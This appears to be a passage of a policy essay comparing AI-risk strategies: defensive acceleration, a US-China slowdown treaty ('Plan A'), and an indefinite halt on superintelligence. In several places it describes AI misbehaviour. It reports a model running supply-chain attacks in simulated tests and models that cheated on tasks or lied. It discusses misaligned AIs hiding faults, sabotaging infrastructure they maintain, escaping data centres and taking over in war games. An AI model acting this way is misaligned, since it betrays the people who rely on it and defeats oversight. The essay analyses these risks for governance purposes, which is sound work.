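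The attackers' result is more complete, since the models took over a whole network while Claude secured some of the parts of one. A proof about a library also doesn't stop intruders from using stolen passwords or badly chosen permissions. But the defenders' result has the advantage that everyone can use a piece of code once somebody has proved it safe, whereas an attacker must break into each network separately.

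Making proofs easier to produce shortens only the first part of *P*. Somebody must still install the verified code, and *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends concrete plans for its adoption. It describes widely used programs of fewer than 200,000 lines as the safer targets, and calls for other measures that can protect larger programs and work sooner. Installation at hospitals and water companies that still run old software will probably be the slowest part of the process, however fast Claude becomes.

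### Where attackers may keep the advantage

Biology is the hardest case for d/acc. Buterin noted in 2023 that a person could design a genetic sequence, order it from a laboratory and receive it within five days, and that it might be impossible to tell who had released the resulting virus. His ideal vaccine programme takes a month. In that time, infections that double every three days grow about a thousandfold, but they grow only 32-fold if cleaner air stretches the doubling time to six days. The vaccine can therefore succeed only if other measures, such as cleaner air, are already slowing the outbreak.

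Those measures don't require the defender to outsmart the attacker. A good filter removes particles from the air whether a person or an AI designed the virus they carry. Toner adds stockpiles of protective equipment, drugs that work against many viruses, and checks on orders for genetic material. These checks stop some attacks before they start, but they work through a limited number of suppliers, so they are closer to control than to decentralised defence.

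Buterin's optimism also rests on problems that people solved late. He cites clean-air policies and the recovery of the ozone layer as cases where deliberate effort and newer technology repaired the harm done by older technology. But Londoners lived through decades of smog before the air improved, and an AI-designed plague might not leave people that long to try again.

Critics in AI safety made a similar point after Buterin's first essay. They said the defences would be fine if superintelligence were fifty years away, but that it might be only six. Buterin called this the most compelling objection he had received and answered it with two measures to slow the danger. One is legal liability, including for the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks to do catastrophic harm. A company that might have to pay for such harm has a reason to secure its computers promptly, which would shorten *P*.

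The other is a "soft pause", which he would support if liability weren't enough. It would cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Manufacturers would build a chip into industrial AI hardware that lets the hardware run only if three international bodies all sign an approval each week. The approval would cover every device or none, so a government couldn't quietly exempt its own army.

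A two-year pause could give a defence that is 18 months late time to catch up, as long as the dangerous model isn't already available for download. Buterin regards both measures as stopgaps, because ordinary computers will eventually do what only industrial ones can do now. The pause also adds a requirement to the original story, because the major powers and chip makers would have to agree on the system before anyone needed it.

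### When the AI running the defences is misaligned

Defenses against outside attackers do little to stop a misaligned AI that already has inside access. An AI that maintains a power company's software, for example, doesn't have to hack its way in and can leave a vulnerability for later use. Current models are capable of such sabotage. In tests by the AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra used fake identities and malicious code to attack simulated open-source projects in 29.2% of simulations (Constantin, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, 2026). Toner says that adaptation buffers are meant for misuse by people and may not work against AI takeover.

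Defenders can reduce how much they have to trust the AI by checking its work. Proofs are the clearest example, because a checker will reject a false proof whether the model that wrote it was deceptive or careless. But a proof is only as useful as the property it establishes, and a program proven never to crash could still send passwords to a stranger. People must therefore either write the specification of what the software may and may not do, or understand it well enough to check it.

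Some other defences need hardly any trust once in place. An air filter has no goals, and a hospital with paper records can keep working through a cyberattack. Defenders can also have AI systems from different developers check one another's work, which is easier when many actors hold powerful AI. These checks fail if the systems share a flaw because their developers trained them in similar ways, or if the systems cooperate against the people who use them.

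Buterin would rather build AI as a tool that responds to people at every step than as an agent that acts alone. This gives people more chances to notice sabotage, but it is slow, and cyber defence often has to be fast. He also doesn't expect it to be enough in the long run, because he argues that people using ordinary tools could not compete with an AI that thinks a thousand times faster. His eventual solution is to connect human brains to computers so closely that people become part of the superintelligence. That would require safe brain implants, and probably much more, before an independent superintelligence arrived.

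Without that merger, d/acc depends on alignment more than its emphasis on filters and secure software suggests. Buterin acknowledged in 2023 that the defences he had described did not yet deal with superintelligence. They are most convincing against people who misuse AI and against AI systems that are dangerous but still limited.

### Staying ahead for centuries

This end state requires someone to keep control from concentrating in one place, though nobody has to seize it. Buterin doubts that a balance among many rival AIs, which some opponents of central control hope for, would last by itself. Ethereum's network once depended too much on a single program, Prysm, and it took deliberate work by Ethereum's supporters, rather than market competition, to reduce Prysm's share from over 70% to under 45%. A superintelligence that could improve itself might pull ahead much faster than any program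 on the Ethereum network, and people might then be unable to restore the balance.

D/acc also requires people to keep choosing defensive technologies. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* points out that people in 2200 would still have to build only technologies that meet d/acc's criteria, long after its present supporters are dead. Religions and markets have passed on their customs for that long, but the reply expresses doubt that culture alone is enough, because incentives often shape culture. Laws and insurance could make defensive technology profitable, though later governments could repeal the laws.

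Convergence Analysis suggests that d/acc might work better as a complement to another plan, such as a moratorium, than alone. This seems right for superintelligence. But d/acc may be the only lasting plan against misuse of weaker models, since their abilities will spread even if the most advanced projects stop.

### The completed list

1. Alignment: AI must be reliable enough to run defences without betraying the people who depend on them. Proofs and simple physical protection reduce the need for trust, but superintelligence would bring it back.

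2. Time: for each dangerous ability, defenders must deploy protection before attackers can obtain it. They must manage this repeatedly, and may need a pause if they fall behind.

3. Access: defenders must get strong models first, and many independent groups must hold them eventually. The best weights must not leak in the meantime.

4. Coordination: the basic story needs no treaty between rivals, but governments must fund or reward defences that companies wouldn't otherwise build. A soft pause or a ban on offensive technologies would need international agreement.

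5. Defence: protection must be good enough in every domain where one attack could be catastrophic, and ordinary organisations must adopt it quickly.

6. Aftermath: people must keep choosing defensive technologies for generations, and must stop any person, company or AI from gaining control over the rest.

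## A coordinated slowdown: the United States and China agree to take longer

Buterin would use a worldwide pause only if defences fell behind. The plan for a coordinated slowdown is mostly a pause, meant to give researchers time to solve alignment before anybody builds superintelligence.

The most detailed published case is Plan A, the main storyline of *AI 2040*. The AI Futures Project presents it as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that American leaders make wise decisions throughout the scenario, while other governments follow their own interests. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the six authors, told Lawfare, an American legal publication, that many ambitious plans turn out to be unworkable once somebody thinks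 through how to carry them out.

*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo, reports the Plan A team's estimate of a 5–20% chance that the plan or something like it happens. Even if governments adopt it, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, and he compares the plan to Russian roulette. He recommends it because he thinks people will more likely than not lose control of AI if the present race continues.

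### From a deal in 2029 to superintelligence in 2040

In the scenario, a series of alarming AI models makes AI the main issue of the 2028 American presidential election. The government fears an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves ever faster. It also fears that China will pull ahead if the United States slows down alone. Events then run as follows:

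1. In 2029, the two countries agree to prevent an intelligence explosion. They stop AI development for about six months while they set up inspections.
2. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips.
3. They locate the existing chips, or about 98.5% of them by the authors' estimate.
4. They allow these chips to run only in licensed data centres that both sides can audit.
5. Companies publish how they train their AI systems, but keep the model weights secret.
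6. From the early 2030s, both governments raise a shared ceiling on AI capability at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, they hold it near the level of the best human experts.
7. AI systems at that level help to solve alignment, and superintelligence follows in 2040.

Only a few companies can design or make advanced AI chips, and all of them are in the United States, China or countries under their influence. The two governments can therefore control new chips by licensing buyers and inspecting the factories. Most existing chips are in data centres too big to hide, and the governments can trace many of the others through sales records.

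Change is still fast in this scenario, though slower than expected without the slowdown. The economy grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid work. Everyone else lives on a dividend from the wealth that AI produces.

### How each side would check the other

The two governments don't trust each other, so the deal must work even if each expects the other to cheat. They could start without new technology. Kokotajlo suggests sending people to every data centre to touch the chips and confirm that they are cold. But that would also shut down the AI services that customers pay for, so he would rather have monitoring devices ready in advance. By one estimate, the first batch would cost a few billion dollars, and monitoring would then add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. With a crash programme, governments could have the monitoring system working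 in 6 to 18 months.

Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, has begun work on one such system. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) describes a pilot that taps the network traffic of a rack of Nvidia chips and repeats computations to check what the chips were doing. The pilot is still far from covering a data centre the size of a town. Letting inspectors walk through the buildings can make up for some of the missing technology. Governments can also search satellite images for undeclared sites, follow chips through customs records and reward insiders who report violations.

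A government can declare only the chips it knows about. Kokotajlo worries that smuggling has left even Chinese officials unsure where some of their country's chips are. If so, China could sincerely want a deal and still be unable to prove that it has no secret project. He therefore favors either enforcing American export controls properly or repealing them.

Critics have called chip tracking a step towards an Orwellian state, a charge that Alexander rejects in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026). *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) raises a narrower objection that is harder to dismiss. It says the monitoring equipment would give governments physical access to almost everything that people and businesses do with AI. The plan reserves some computing power for services that keep no record of users' requests, but caps it at the equivalent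 of 100,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, compared with 100 billion for services without this protection. Kokotajlo replied that the plan would still work with a much larger private share, but that wouldn't stop a government from breaking its promise of privacy once the equipment is in place.

### What a hidden project could do

The AI Futures Project assumes that China will try to hide some chips. Its analysts were 80% confident that a secret effort starting a year before the deal could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States clear evidence of cheating. In their most detailed case, a project beneath a hydroelectric power station has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s. The world has the equivalent of about 200 million at the start of 2029, and companies use about half of that for AI research.

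Kokotajlo argues that anyone who thinks such a small project could quickly build a superintelligence should be even more afraid of the present race. The companies have 200 times as much computing power for research as the hidden project. If the speed of research rises with the square root of computing power, they would work about 14 times as fast, and work that took the hidden project two years would take them less than two months.

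This is a good argument for making a deal, but it doesn't show that the deal would hold. Once the companies stop at the shared ceiling, a hidden project can keep going and copy what they publish. The paper therefore recommends that most progress come from additional chips rather than better algorithms, because a hidden project can copy algorithms but not chips. It calculates that, with these precautions, a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

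### Why the pause must end within a decade or two

Ten years is also about how long the deal can be expected to last. *AI 2040* estimates a 48% chance that it will collapse or suffer serious damage within a decade, as Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (2026). If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 6% annually, and the deal's chance of surviving without serious damage would be 52% over ten years, 27% over twenty and 4% over fifty.

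The average time to failure would be about 16 years, far less than the several hundred years that Convergence Analysis asks of an end state, so Plan A can succeed only if people use the deal to reach something safer. Kokotajlo hopes the yearly risk will fall as both economies come to depend on the deal, but the precedents Alexander cites are discouraging. The START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted for a few decades before Russia's war in Ukraine undermined them. By his count, the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years.

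Better hardware and algorithms also limit how long a slowdown can last. Suppose training a dangerous AI takes ten million chips at first, and the number halves every year. Training one would take about 10,000 chips after ten years and about ten after twenty. Inspectors might find 10,000 chips, but they could never be sure that nobody had ten. The same trend shortens the time Toner's defenders have to prepare. Alexander also thinks that a long enough delay would leave people exposed to other dangers that AI could help prevent, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war.

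The authors' modelling suggested that the best length for the slowdown was close to ten years, though Kokotajlo would extend it if the deal looked stable or alignment was going badly. If he were convinced that such deals could last for decades, he would lean towards a full halt.

### Alignment research by AIs that nobody fully trusts

The deadline adds a requirement that a longer pause might avoid. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment alone in ten years, so they would need help from AI systems before they know that those systems are trustworthy. The AIs would work in guarded data centres, watched constantly by people and by AIs from other companies and countries.

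Kokotajlo dismisses the idea that a few months would be enough. Developers can't simply correct each fault as it appears, because a misaligned AI that understands its situation might hide its faults until it no longer needs to. They may have to restart some training runs with a different design. A safer design may also need ten times as much computing power, which is one reason he wants governments to keep building data centres during the slowdown.

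He thinks a billion AIs could solve the problem in a few years if they were honest, as good as human researchers and 100 times as fast. They would do 100 billion years' worth of research each year. But people would still have to tell good work from careless or misleading work, and they would be no faster than before. In Alexander's account, the first AIs help researchers build more trustworthy ones, which then do the work that must hold for superintelligence. A mistake in the first round could pass unnoticed into the second.

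Soares expects this kind of error. But Mowshowitz reports that Soares sees some value in attempting Plan A, because it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to stop altogether.

If researchers haven't solved alignment by 2040, the plan allows the pause to continue. According to the plan's figures, there is an almost even chance that the deal will have collapsed or been seriously damaged by then.

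### Who judges the evidence

The authors worry most that regulators will mistake a dangerous AI for a safe one and approve it. This could happen at any time, but Kokotajlo thinks it is most likely in the early years, when regulators have the least experience. Better monitoring can't remove the danger, because someone still has to decide whether an odd result is a warning or a measurement error, and officials who want their country's companies to succeed have a reason to dismiss it as an error.

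The proposed solution is to let everyone see the research. A rival company has the expertise to spot a flaw and an interest in pointing it out, so regulators would hear both sides, as a court does. Outsiders see much less today. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, recently questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta about the risk of losing control of their systems. One of its staff describes the process in Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* (2026). METR had to show in advance how each question related to the risk, so it couldn't just ask the companies to describe their training in detail. Lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss them. In a related exercise, one employee spent three weeks testing a company's defences from inside and couldn't tell his manager how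 it was going.

The same writer expects governments to settle for audits by outside organisations, because full publication would reveal some of the companies' most valuable secrets. Kokotajlo agrees that full publication is probably the least likely part of Plan A. Some of his co-authors thought ordinary audits might be enough. Some critics would restrict publication instead, because it also helps people who want to build dangerous AI.

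The AI Futures Project has run about 100 war games, in which players act as governments, companies and AIs. In about ten of them, the players began with an informal agreement to try something like Plan A, and these games went better on average. In one that went badly, the players limited computing power but couldn't see what companies used it for. To be safe, they cut it so far that alignment research made little progress. A new American administration then lifted the limits, and a misaligned AI took over.

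Whoever plays the AIs decides whether they are misaligned, so the games can't show how likely such an outcome is. They do suggest which parts of the plan would be risky to drop. Ryan Greenblatt, another co-author, believes that Plan A would still be useful if governments carried it out only partly or badly. But he considers very strong transparency part of the plan's core, and this game lacked it.

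### When the two sides disagree

One episode in the scenario shows how the deal would work. In 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning on the job. The method could be extremely valuable, but tests before release would mean much less if an AI could pick up new abilities afterwards. Chinese regulators think the research is fine, while American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten each other and yell until Xi agrees to a ban in both countries.

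*Is it Actually a Deal?* calls this only half of a deal. Countries sign agreements partly to settle disputes by rules instead of threats, as World Trade Organization members set out to do. Plan A has no such rules, and the critic suspects that any the United States accepted would be unacceptable to China. Kokotajlo replied that the authors would welcome a better procedure, and that published research with case-by-case bargaining would still improve on the present. He may be right, but the objection is also about whether governments would sign, and they are more likely to hesitate if they can't tell how a dispute would end.

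If the deal broke down, companies could race again with all the chips they had built in the meantime. Kokotajlo says a race that would have taken a year in 2029 might take a month in 2033. Under the proposed safeguard, called mutually assured compute destruction, each country could destroy the data centres that the other has built since signing. The new chips might stop working unless the rival country kept sending a code. Each country could also build on land that the other can easily reach, such as Mongolia for American data centres and Canada for Chinese ones, though Kokotajlo would accept other hosts if Canadians objected.

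The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in some important ways. Radar can detect missiles, whereas experts may argue for months about whether a piece of AI research is dangerous. A country might also decide not to punish a violation, because its rival would destroy its data centres in return. As AI becomes a larger part of the economy, losing data centres would do more damage, so the threat to punish violations becomes less credible.

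Kokotajlo wants the threat to be expensive to carry out, so that nobody uses it in a trade dispute. He accepts that it might then fail in a doubtful case. For example, an American company might claim that it can now let its AI improve itself safely, and other governments might be uneasy but not frightened enough to wreck the world economy. If the company were wrong, the plan would fail even though nobody had hidden anything.

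Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, would limit the number of chips instead and let algorithms improve. His version is safer than Plan A if the deal collapses, because companies would first have to build new data centres, which takes time. Plan A is safer if somebody cheats, because people can't undo the discovery of a better algorithm, and a hidden project could use it too. Kokotajlo considers both reasonable.

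### Why either government would sign

Under Plan A, the United States gives up its lead in algorithms by publishing them but keeps its lead in chips. In return, it gets some assurance that it won't lose control of AI, end up at war with a frightened rival, or have a president or chief executive use AI to become a dictator. Kokotajlo thinks any one of these should be reason enough to accept the plan. People who don't expect superintelligence soon will disagree, and Mowshowitz, who does expect it, accepts that they should oppose the plan.

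China would gain the published research and an end to a race it is losing. But Kokotajlo thinks its leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously yet and believe time is on their side. The critic of the deal puts the American lead in AI at about eight months, but points out that China is ahead in batteries, industrial robots and electricity generation. He doubts that a confident rising power would accept such invasive inspections to avoid a defeat it doesn't expect.

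Kokotajlo answers that whichever country is behind has more reason to want a deal. But both must sign, and the country that is ahead has less reason to. If he had to guess, he would say the United States is the less likely of the two to sign. Friedman makes the related point that a shared fear of disaster doesn't by itself give the two countries a deal that each gains by keeping.

One way around the problem is for the United States to start slowing down by itself. Kokotajlo now wishes the scenario had started this way, because China would take an offer more seriously from a country that had already made sacrifices. He suggests requiring American companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and 20% for research and training, which now take perhaps half. He guesses this would slow progress by 25–50%. It might slow China too, since he thinks much of China's progress comes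 from copying American work. It would also offer some protection if a breakthrough came while the two governments were still negotiating.

Leaders may agree only when it is too late. In many of the war games that started without a deal, the United States and China eventually agreed to shut AI down, but usually after a dangerous AI had escaped. The authors would like the deal to start at least a year before AI can automate AI research, partly because a hidden project is much more dangerous after that point.

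### Misuse during the slowdown and control after it

Plan A spreads powerful AI among several companies and countries so that nobody has a monopoly. It therefore shares many of the requirements of defensive acceleration. Its answer to terrorism combines stronger defences with models that refuse dangerous requests and whose weights stay secret. Kokotajlo admits that this answer is less satisfying than the rest of the plan.

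Around 2040, once researchers are confident that the AIs are aligned, governments give them the final say over the most dangerous decisions. People still run everyday policy, but an AI controls the nuclear missiles and will refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup. Alexander argues that people would be the cause of war, cheating or the collapse of the deal, so aligned AIs can remove the dangers that made the slowdown urgent. If those AIs then want to take until 2100 to prepare for superintelligence, he would let them.

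This could provide the existential security that the deal lacks, but it would be hard to reverse if researchers were wrong about alignment. Mowshowitz would prefer a slower handover than the one in the scenario, and thinks its authors would too.

The years before the handover also carry a political risk. A reader of *Is it Actually a Deal?* argued that any group of governments able to carry out Plan A could also carry out a version in which it kept the power for itself. Kokotajlo replied that several governments, some of them democratic, would still be far better than one global dictator. His argument depends on the democracies remaining democratic when most of their citizens no longer earn a living.

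### The planners' own research list

The AI Futures Project followed the scenario with a list of research it wants done. Most of the list concerns coordination: better estimates of what a hidden project could achieve, better ways to prevent, deter or detect one, and more work on verification. On the question of time, the group asks for equally detailed scenarios of rival plans, including a version that limits chips more than algorithms.

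The questions about American government and the economy mainly concern what happens afterward. The group is especially unsure how to regulate AI companies and how society should govern itself once very advanced AI is widespread. It also wants economists to examine its forecast of explosive growth, since many expect growth to stay near 3% a year. Slower growth would leave less money for the dividend but also make breaking the deal less tempting.

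The list has no separate headings for alignment or defence, although the scenario's supplements discuss both. The list is mostly about whether the deal could hold. Given what the authors fear most, a useful addition would be research on how regulators can recognise a mistaken claim that an AI is safe, particularly when the AI helped write the claim.

### The completed list

1. Alignment: AIs about as capable as top human experts must do useful alignment research before people fully trust them. People must be able to judge that research well enough to rely on it for superintelligence.

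2. Time: the deal must begin before AI automates AI research and last for about ten years. No country needs a large lead, but hidden projects must stay far behind.

3. Access: companies must publish their research while keeping the weights secret, and several companies and countries must have models of similar strength.

4. Coordination: the United States and China must both sign, account for their own chips and accept inspections. They also need a way to settle disputes without destroying each other's data centres, and other countries with large AI projects or chip industries must join.

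5. Defence: data centres must prevent both theft and escape. The wider world needs protection against misuse while strong AI spreads.

6. Aftermath: governments must share the new wealth and keep AI from becoming a tool of dictatorship. By the time the deal fails or ends, they need aligned AI or some other lasting protection to take its place.

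## An indefinite halt: a similar treaty with a different destination

Plan A slows AI development so that AI systems can help people solve alignment within about ten years. A halt would stop development for decades or indefinitely, before AI becomes that capable. The end state of a halt is a world without superintelligence, where people keep using the AI they already have.

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The team drafted it because they believe developers are not on track to solve alignment in time. Automatic training sets an AI model's weights, and nobody can adjust them by hand to give the model a particular goal. Developers were also failing at easier problems. Users could still trick leading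 models into giving answers that developers had tried to block, and some models cheated on tasks or lied.

These failures show that training methods were unreliable in 2025, but they don't show that better methods will take decades. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody knows how hard alignment is, and see this as a reason to prepare for a long halt. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify one.

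### What the draft agreement would forbid

The United States and China would lead a coalition through an executive council, which other powerful states could join later. The main limits apply to the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the treaty bans training.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the coalition must approve and monitor it.
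- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission.

The ban would cover new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, but people could keep using DeepSeek-R1 itself. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about a week to reach the lower training threshold and two years to reach the upper one. A hidden site with 100,000 chips would pass the upper threshold in under three hours. The treaty therefore depends more on finding chips than on the exact thresholds.

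As under Plan A, limits on chips would become less effective as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. To give the same protection, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, which may be impossible and which the team considers wrong in any case.

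Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate. An entirely different approach to AI might need so little computation that chip limits would hardly matter.

The treaty would therefore ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect. It would allow work on narrower systems, such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research. To detect violations, governments could interview these people, encourage whistleblowers and use intelligence services. Inspectors would also check that permitted training used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had broken the research ban.

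This is probably the hardest part of the treaty to verify, because researchers can develop ideas without a data center. It would become even harder once AI could do the research itself. Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before then, because governments would otherwise have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. That may leave little time, since a Plan A co-author wrote in the AI Futures Project's discussion on LessWrong in July 2026 that companies seemed close to automating AI research.

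### Building the means to stop

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to sign the full treaty soon, so they propose starting with measures that build trust and make AI projects more transparent. The team's earlier paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also separates the ability to stop from the decision to do so. It calls for an "Off Switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions that would let governments halt dangerous AI worldwide. Governments could build one together even if they disagree about the danger.

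The paper describes three stages of a halt. Governments might first have to deal with an emergency, such as an AI that has escaped from its developer. A pause of months or years would then give them time to arrange a moratorium that could last for decades. They could skip the emergency stage if they acted early enough.

The closest precedents are the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-damaging chemicals. In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher explained that AI is a harder case because private companies lead its development, more powerful AI is both more useful and more dangerous, and many people don't yet see it as a threat. The market for ozone-damaging chemicals was also small, at about $10 billion.

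A halt also needs almost every country that could build advanced AI to join. According to Scher and colleagues, if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next competitor might take a couple of years. Members would use export controls and sanctions to pressure countries outside the treaty, and could disrupt their AI projects as a last resort. In an earlier paper, the team rates the risk of war under a halt as low. That seems reasonable while the major powers agree, but less so if one of them leaves and the others have to decide whether to attack its data centres.

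*AI 2040* includes a shutdown called Plan S. *Executive summary*, a reader's guide to the scenario, quotes the authors' preferred version, in which the world stops making its best AIs more capable, spends several years planning, and then resumes. This version is much closer to Plan A than MIRI's proposal is. The authors would favour Plan S over Plan A to the extent that they expected the deal to last and more capable AIs to be either of little help with safety or too dangerous to build. One of them said on LessWrong that Plan S might be the better plan.

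### What the two treaties have in common

An indefinite halt and a slowdown have most of the same requirements. For either one, the United States and China must find the existing chips, track new ones and let inspectors check what the chips are running. Both treaties should begin before AI can automate AI research, and neither requires one country to have a large lead.

Plan A depends on work by highly capable AIs that nobody yet fully trusts, whereas an indefinite halt doesn't require such AIs to exist. Under a halt, existing models must be safe enough to stay in use, but researchers have until the halt ends to solve alignment.

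The world would also face fewer new kinds of attack. Scher and colleagues doubt that defences could keep up with continued AI progress. A halt would give defenders time, but it wouldn't remove models that people have already downloaded.

The remaining differences concern research, chips and the length of the agreement.

### Whether to publish algorithmic research

Plan A requires companies to publish their research so that rivals and outside experts can spot a dangerous design. In the LessWrong discussion, a reader objected that somebody might publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Controls on giant data centres would then do little. The reader wanted only researchers with security clearance to see advanced work, with criminal penalties for disclosing it. Chinese officials and researchers would always be present in American laboratories, and Americans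 in Chinese ones. The reader cited long-standing American secrecy about radar and nuclear weapons as evidence that such restrictions can work.

One of Plan A's authors replied that secrecy would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI and the companies' arguments that their systems are safe. But he was open to stricter controls if governments would support them and could limit the harm to free speech. The reader answered that this reply assumed companies would keep releasing new models, when the reader wanted them to release none.

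Their answers follow from their end states. A slowdown produces a series of increasingly capable AIs, and regulators could approve something dangerous at each step, so outside scrutiny is very valuable. In a halt there are few new models to examine, and a published shortcut to superintelligence could make the agreement unenforceable.

But secrecy wouldn't make such a shortcut safe. Another participant pointed out that if American and Chinese inspectors both knew of one, either government could use it in secret. The reader who wanted secrecy agreed that this would be disastrous, put the chance of human extinction within three years at 95%, and said the main benefit of secrecy was delay. If so, a halt has to prevent the discovery as well as its publication, which supports MIRI's decision to ban the research.

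Plan A also expects publication to slow research, because companies have less reason to pay for discoveries that competitors can copy. But publication might instead speed research up by attracting scientists who want to publish. A participant in the discussion reported that one of Plan A's authors found this argument compelling when he heard it on a podcast, and accepted that regulation would have to cause most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress.

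Publication could also make a broken deal more dangerous. Tom Davidson points out in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that regulators would ban the riskiest algorithms only after companies had published them. A country that left the deal could then use all of them almost at once. Supporters of a slowdown may accept that risk in return for better scrutiny, but under a halt there would be much less to scrutinise.

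### Whether to keep building data centres

Plan A needs large data centres to run millions of AI workers, and it calls for most progress to come from adding chips. According to *Executive summary*, co-author Thomas Larsen sets three conditions for building more: scaling up quickly must bring large benefits, inspections must be reliable, and the threat to destroy the data centres if the deal fails must be credible.

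Under a halt, the first condition mostly disappears. Extra chips might serve more users of existing AI, but they would also help any country that decided to break the agreement. Even so, MIRI's draft lets people keep their chips and factories make more under supervision. Scher and colleagues chose this partly to preserve the benefits of current AI and partly to make the treaty easier to accept. They acknowledge that a country with plenty of chips might build superintelligence before others could stop it. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more.

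A participant in the LessWrong discussion wanted governments to destroy many existing chips, the most advanced factories and the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits, and to disperse the teams that know how to build them. The participant estimated that rebuilding would then take 10 to 20 years. China's experience gives this estimate some support. According to another comment, China has been trying to build an EUV machine since about 2019. Reuters reported that a team there had completed a prototype by 2025, and that the government wanted working chips from it by 2028. Even if China meets that target, the work will have taken about nine years, with help from former engineers from ASML, the Dutch company that makes these machines.

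The same participant thought governments would be better at controlling factories than algorithms. In an imagined example, an Indian company publishes a way to make its AI smoother to use, and academics slowly notice that the AI also seems smarter. American regulators have 200 staff and many other complaints. By the time they start talking to their Indian counterparts, European and American companies have copied the method. A new chip factory would be much easier to recognise and harder to copy.

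One Plan A author thought that dismantling the supply chain might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about hidden projects. A secret site with 100,000 chips would remain far behind the legal projects under Plan A, but it might be the most powerful AI project anywhere if the world had given up most of its chips. It could keep improving its algorithms through the 2030s while governments argued about how to restart development.

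The participant replied that most chips fail after about five years of use, so a project that couldn't buy replacements would lose most of its computing power. Even a successful project might need robots and factories that other countries would notice. Chip failure is a strong reason for a halt to shrink the chip supply, although a project that used its chips sparingly might keep them longer.

The published version of Plan S allows chip factories to expand and chip research to continue. Another participant called this a mistake because the race would restart with far more computing power. Davidson makes a similar complaint about the data centres in Plan A, but those would at least run AIs that help with alignment in the meantime. A halt would create the same danger with much less benefit.

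### What people would do with the extra decades

MIRI's draft suggests conditions for ending the halt. Alignment researchers would need a record of solving problems over many years, and experts would need to agree that the researchers' methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would need to be able to prevent misuse, and a single, globally monitored project would carry out further development. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

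Scher and colleagues wouldn't rely on AI to speed up the research. The first AIs able to help might not be good enough to solve the problem, and more capable ones would be more dangerous. People would also need to have aligned these AIs already, or be able to get honest work out of them even if they are misaligned. Soares has the same doubt about Plan A. Without AI's help, a halt has to last long enough for human researchers to do the work.

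If human researchers are unlikely to solve alignment in ten years, they might not solve it in fifty either. Some supporters of a halt would therefore use the time for human intelligence enhancement, making people smarter through genetics or brain technology. In the LessWrong discussion, a participant imagined raising intelligence worldwide by three standard deviations, or about 45 IQ points. The average person would then be as intelligent as someone who ranks first among roughly 740 people today. The participant compared deciding to build superintelligence to making an irreversible life decision, which nobody should do while drunk or tired.

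Kokotajlo gives enhancement little weight. He thinks other changes could prepare the world as well, such as better public debate, more reliable lie detectors, or a rule that developers must prove their systems safe. He also worries that smarter people might build superintelligence faster, since many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI are already very intelligent. Unsafe brain implants could make people less stable while they worked on it. He argues that enhancing the whole population would take at least 40 years, because most people would want to see the first enhanced children grow up before choosing enhancement for their own. He thinks it very unlikely even within 60 years.

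His point about today's companies is less persuasive under a treaty, since some people may have joined those companies only because they thought they couldn't stop the race. His point about time is stronger. Other participants thought changing embryos was more promising than changing adult brains, and one thought it quite likely to work within a couple of decades. If it worked in 20 years and the first children began research at 25, the halt would have to last 45 years before they could contribute.

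One of Plan A's authors puts the risk that such a deal collapses or becomes much less effective at 35–40% within five years, or about 8–10% a year. At that rate, an agreement would have a 1–2% chance of staying intact for 45 years. For an even chance, the risk would have to fall to about 1.5% a year. Human intelligence enhancement is a requirement only for people who think unenhanced researchers can't solve alignment, and it makes their plan depend much more on a stable treaty.

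### If the agreement collapses

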